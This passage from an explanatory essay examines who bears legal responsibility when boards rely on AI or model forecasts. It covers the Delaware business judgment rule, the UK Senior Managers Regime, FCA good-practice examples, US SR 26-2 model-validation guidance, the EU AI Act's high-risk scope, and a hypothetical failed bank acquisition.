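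Montagnani and Passador are right that a board can't claim credit for a judgement it never made. But the business judgment rule doesn't rest only on the board having made the judgement itself. Judges also know less about business than directors do, and hindsight makes a failed risk look more foolish than it was. Investors who own shares in many companies may also want each board to take risks that directors would avoid if they feared liability. These other reasons are just as strong when the forecast comes from a system that nobody fully understands. Boards have also long relied on engineers and actuaries whose calculations they couldn't follow, although they could ask an actuary what would change her mind.

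The two sides would agree about most cases, since both want directors to ask questions and keep evidence that they did. They would be more likely to disagree about a board whose minutes record every quarter that it "reviewed the model", with a validation report attached, although no director ever asked a question or considered rejecting a forecast. This board would have some of the evidence Matera lists as useful, which includes minutes of substantive discussion and documented tests. Montagnani and Passador would see its reviews as an empty ritual. A Delaware court would probably side with the board, because its paperwork would make bad faith very hard to prove.

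### Named managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals in financial firms personally answerable for defined areas of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reasonable steps are those the regulator could reasonably expect from someone in her position. She may delegate the work, but she must choose a suitable person and keep supervising.

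UK financial regulators can penalise an executive for breaking the conduct rules that apply to her personally, even if her firm broke no rule. One of these rules requires her to act with due skill, care and diligence. The regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays for breaking this rule after he tried to identify a whistleblower.

A wrong forecast doesn't in itself break a rule, so a senior manager is at risk only if she or the firm also did something wrong. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people couldn't get at their money. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. He had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. Many firms are in a similar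 position with AI because they rely on suppliers' assurances about the most important systems they have bought.

It isn't always obvious which manager is responsible for an AI system. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the FCA's David Geale said that somebody is always "on the hook". The committee's chair suggested the chief executive and the chief risk officer, and Geale replied that it could also be the head of the business unit. The regulators have decided against creating a separate senior role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that in many firms attention will therefore fall on the head of operations, who normally runs the technology. For a pricing model, the head of sales and the head of operations might each think the other was responsible.

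Geale also told the committee that his supervisors don't examine the code of individual models. They ask what a firm expected a system to do, compare this with the results for customers and look at the firm's controls. This is sensible for a chatbot that serves thousands of people a day, because bad results soon show up in complaints. But a forecast that a board uses once gives supervisors only one result to check, and it may arrive years later.

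MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the regulators in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about the systems they answer for.

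The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They apply both to AI that supports staff decisions and to systems that deal with customers, so they cover forecasts.

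Some firms introduced AI before deciding who was in charge of it, according to the National Law Review. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge a decision, and adding controls afterwards still left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm did better by having an independent ethics panel examine each proposed use beforehand.

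In other examples, some firms accepted suppliers' claims without testing them, although a firm remains accountable for AI that it outsources. Another firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the supplier retired the model. Good practice for senior managers includes seeking the information and expertise they need to understand the risks in their area, and making sure that human oversight is more than a formality.

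The examples only partly answer the committee's question. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it. But the FCA leaves each firm to judge how much checking is proportionate, so a senior manager can't look up how many tests would count as reasonable steps. Still, if she makes a mistake that the FCA has publicly described, she will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected her to avoid it.

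### How American supervisors expect banks to check models

American bank supervisors also issue guidance on the models themselves. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies published *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on the subject since 2011. The new guidance is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It defines model risk as the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Even an accurate model can be risky if people use it for something it wasn't designed to do.

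The agencies describe three main kinds of check:

- **Independent challenge.** Experts who have no stake in the model question its assumptions and get faults corrected. They need technical knowledge, independence and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. An analyst whose bonus depends on an acquisition lacks independence, while a junior validator whom the head of acquisitions can ignore lacks standing.
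- **Validation.** The bank examines whether the model's design makes sense and compares its output with what actually happened. It normally does this before first using the model.
- **Monitoring.** The bank keeps checking whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Suppose a bank has a model that forecasts the revenue of businesses it might buy. It will have made too few acquisitions to test the model on its own history, but it can use 40 past acquisitions by other banks. For each one, the model gives a range that should contain the actual revenue 80 per cent of the time. If the ranges are right, about 32 of the 40 should contain the result, with a standard deviation of

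$$\sqrt{40 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 2.5.$$

If only 24 of the 40 results fall within the model's ranges, those ranges are almost certainly too narrow. A model with accurate ranges would do that badly only about 0.3 per cent of the time, assuming the results are independent. The validators wouldn't have to reject the model, but they should tell the board about the problem.

A takeover can leave little time for validation, because a bidder may have only days to decide. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it. In that case the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider restricting its use. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if a supplier won't reveal its code.

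The SR 26-2 guidance isn't binding, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if they show that poor model management led a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to include. It covers a machine-learning model that predicts revenue from past acquisitions, but not a chatbot that an analyst asks for a revenue forecast. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. A chatbot's forecast may need more checking than the model's, because nobody may have tested it on past acquisitions, so a sensible bank would apply the same three checks to both.

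### When the EU AI Act applies

The human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once these duties take effect, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them, and companies that use the systems must assign that supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether a forecast is high-risk depends mainly on whom it is about and what the company does with it.

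| What the system forecasts | Usually high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Next month's demand for a product | No |
| How many staff a shop will need on Saturday | No |
| How well an employee will perform, to help decide on promotion or dismissal | Yes |
| Whether a company will repay a loan | No |
| Whether a person will repay a loan | Yes |
| The revenue of a business that the company may buy | No |

Montagnani and Passador name strategic risk management, alongside employment and credit, as an area where the Act matters to boards, but strategic risk management is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. They also point out that the Act doesn't regulate boards directly. It can still affect directors, because they authorise and rely on systems that the company may use only if it meets the Act's requirements. The same applies to directors of companies based outside the EU whose systems affect the EU market.

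### A bank's failed acquisition

Suppose a Delaware company owns a large American bank and a British subsidiary. Its board considers a plan for the subsidiary to buy a British card-payments business for $2 billion. A machine-learning model from an outside supplier forecasts that the business's annual revenue will reach $500 million by the third year. The chief financial officer presents the forecast at two meetings, and the directors question her about it before approving the purchase. Revenue reaches only $300 million, and the group writes off $900 million.

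The chief executive and chief financial officer will have to explain the loss to the board and shareholders. American supervisors may ask how the bank tested the model. In Britain, regulators may ask the senior manager responsible for the payments business what she did to check the forecast. The supplier's duties come mainly from its contract, which may well limit what it has to pay.

The directors will probably pay nothing. They asked questions and relied on an officer, so the business judgment rule and section 141(e) protect them. Even if they had asked too few questions, the charter clause would protect them from damages.

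The chief financial officer has less legal protection, because section 141(e) doesn't cover officers and the charter clause doesn't cover claims on the company's behalf. But a plaintiff would have to prove gross negligence. The board would also have to decide to sue her, or shareholders would have to persuade a court that the board couldn't make that decision fairly. She is much more likely to lose her bonus or her job than to pay damages.

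On these facts, supervisors would have little reason to punish anyone for this one mistake. The Federal Reserve can't act just because the bank departed from SR 26-2. The British regulators would have to find that the subsidiary had broken a rule or that the manager had, for example by failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The EU AI Act's oversight duties don't apply to this forecast.

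| Change in the facts | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The directors approved the deal in 20 minutes without asking about the forecast | They may have breached the duty of care but would still owe no damages |
| Validators told the directors that the model was overconfident, and they decided that the price was low enough anyway | They would be protected, because weighing that risk is a business judgement |
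| The chief financial officer deliberately hid the validators' findings | She could be liable for acting in bad faith, but directors who didn't know would be protected |
| The directors knew the forecast was false and approved the deal to please the chief executive | They could owe damages personally, because the charter clause doesn't cover bad faith |
| The chief executive told investors that independent experts had tested the model when nobody had | Investors could sue him and the company for securities fraud, as Zillow's investors did |
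| The British manager ignored warnings that the subsidiary couldn't safely handle the new customers' money, and it broke the rules on protecting it | The regulators could fine or ban her |

In most of these cases, people get into legal trouble for hiding something, lying or ignoring a warning, not for trusting a poor forecast.

The group's shareholders bear the $900 million loss, while the former owners of the payments business keep the high price they received. The directors may also lose money as shareholders. A director who owns 0.02 per cent of the group bears $180,000 of the loss, which may give her more reason to question the next forecast than the risk of a lawsuit does.

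Some employees of the payments business may lose their jobs. Delaware directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so these employees couldn't sue them over the forecast. British law requires an employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days to consult the employees' representatives and give its reasons. The company could cite disappointing revenue without explaining why it had expected $500 million.
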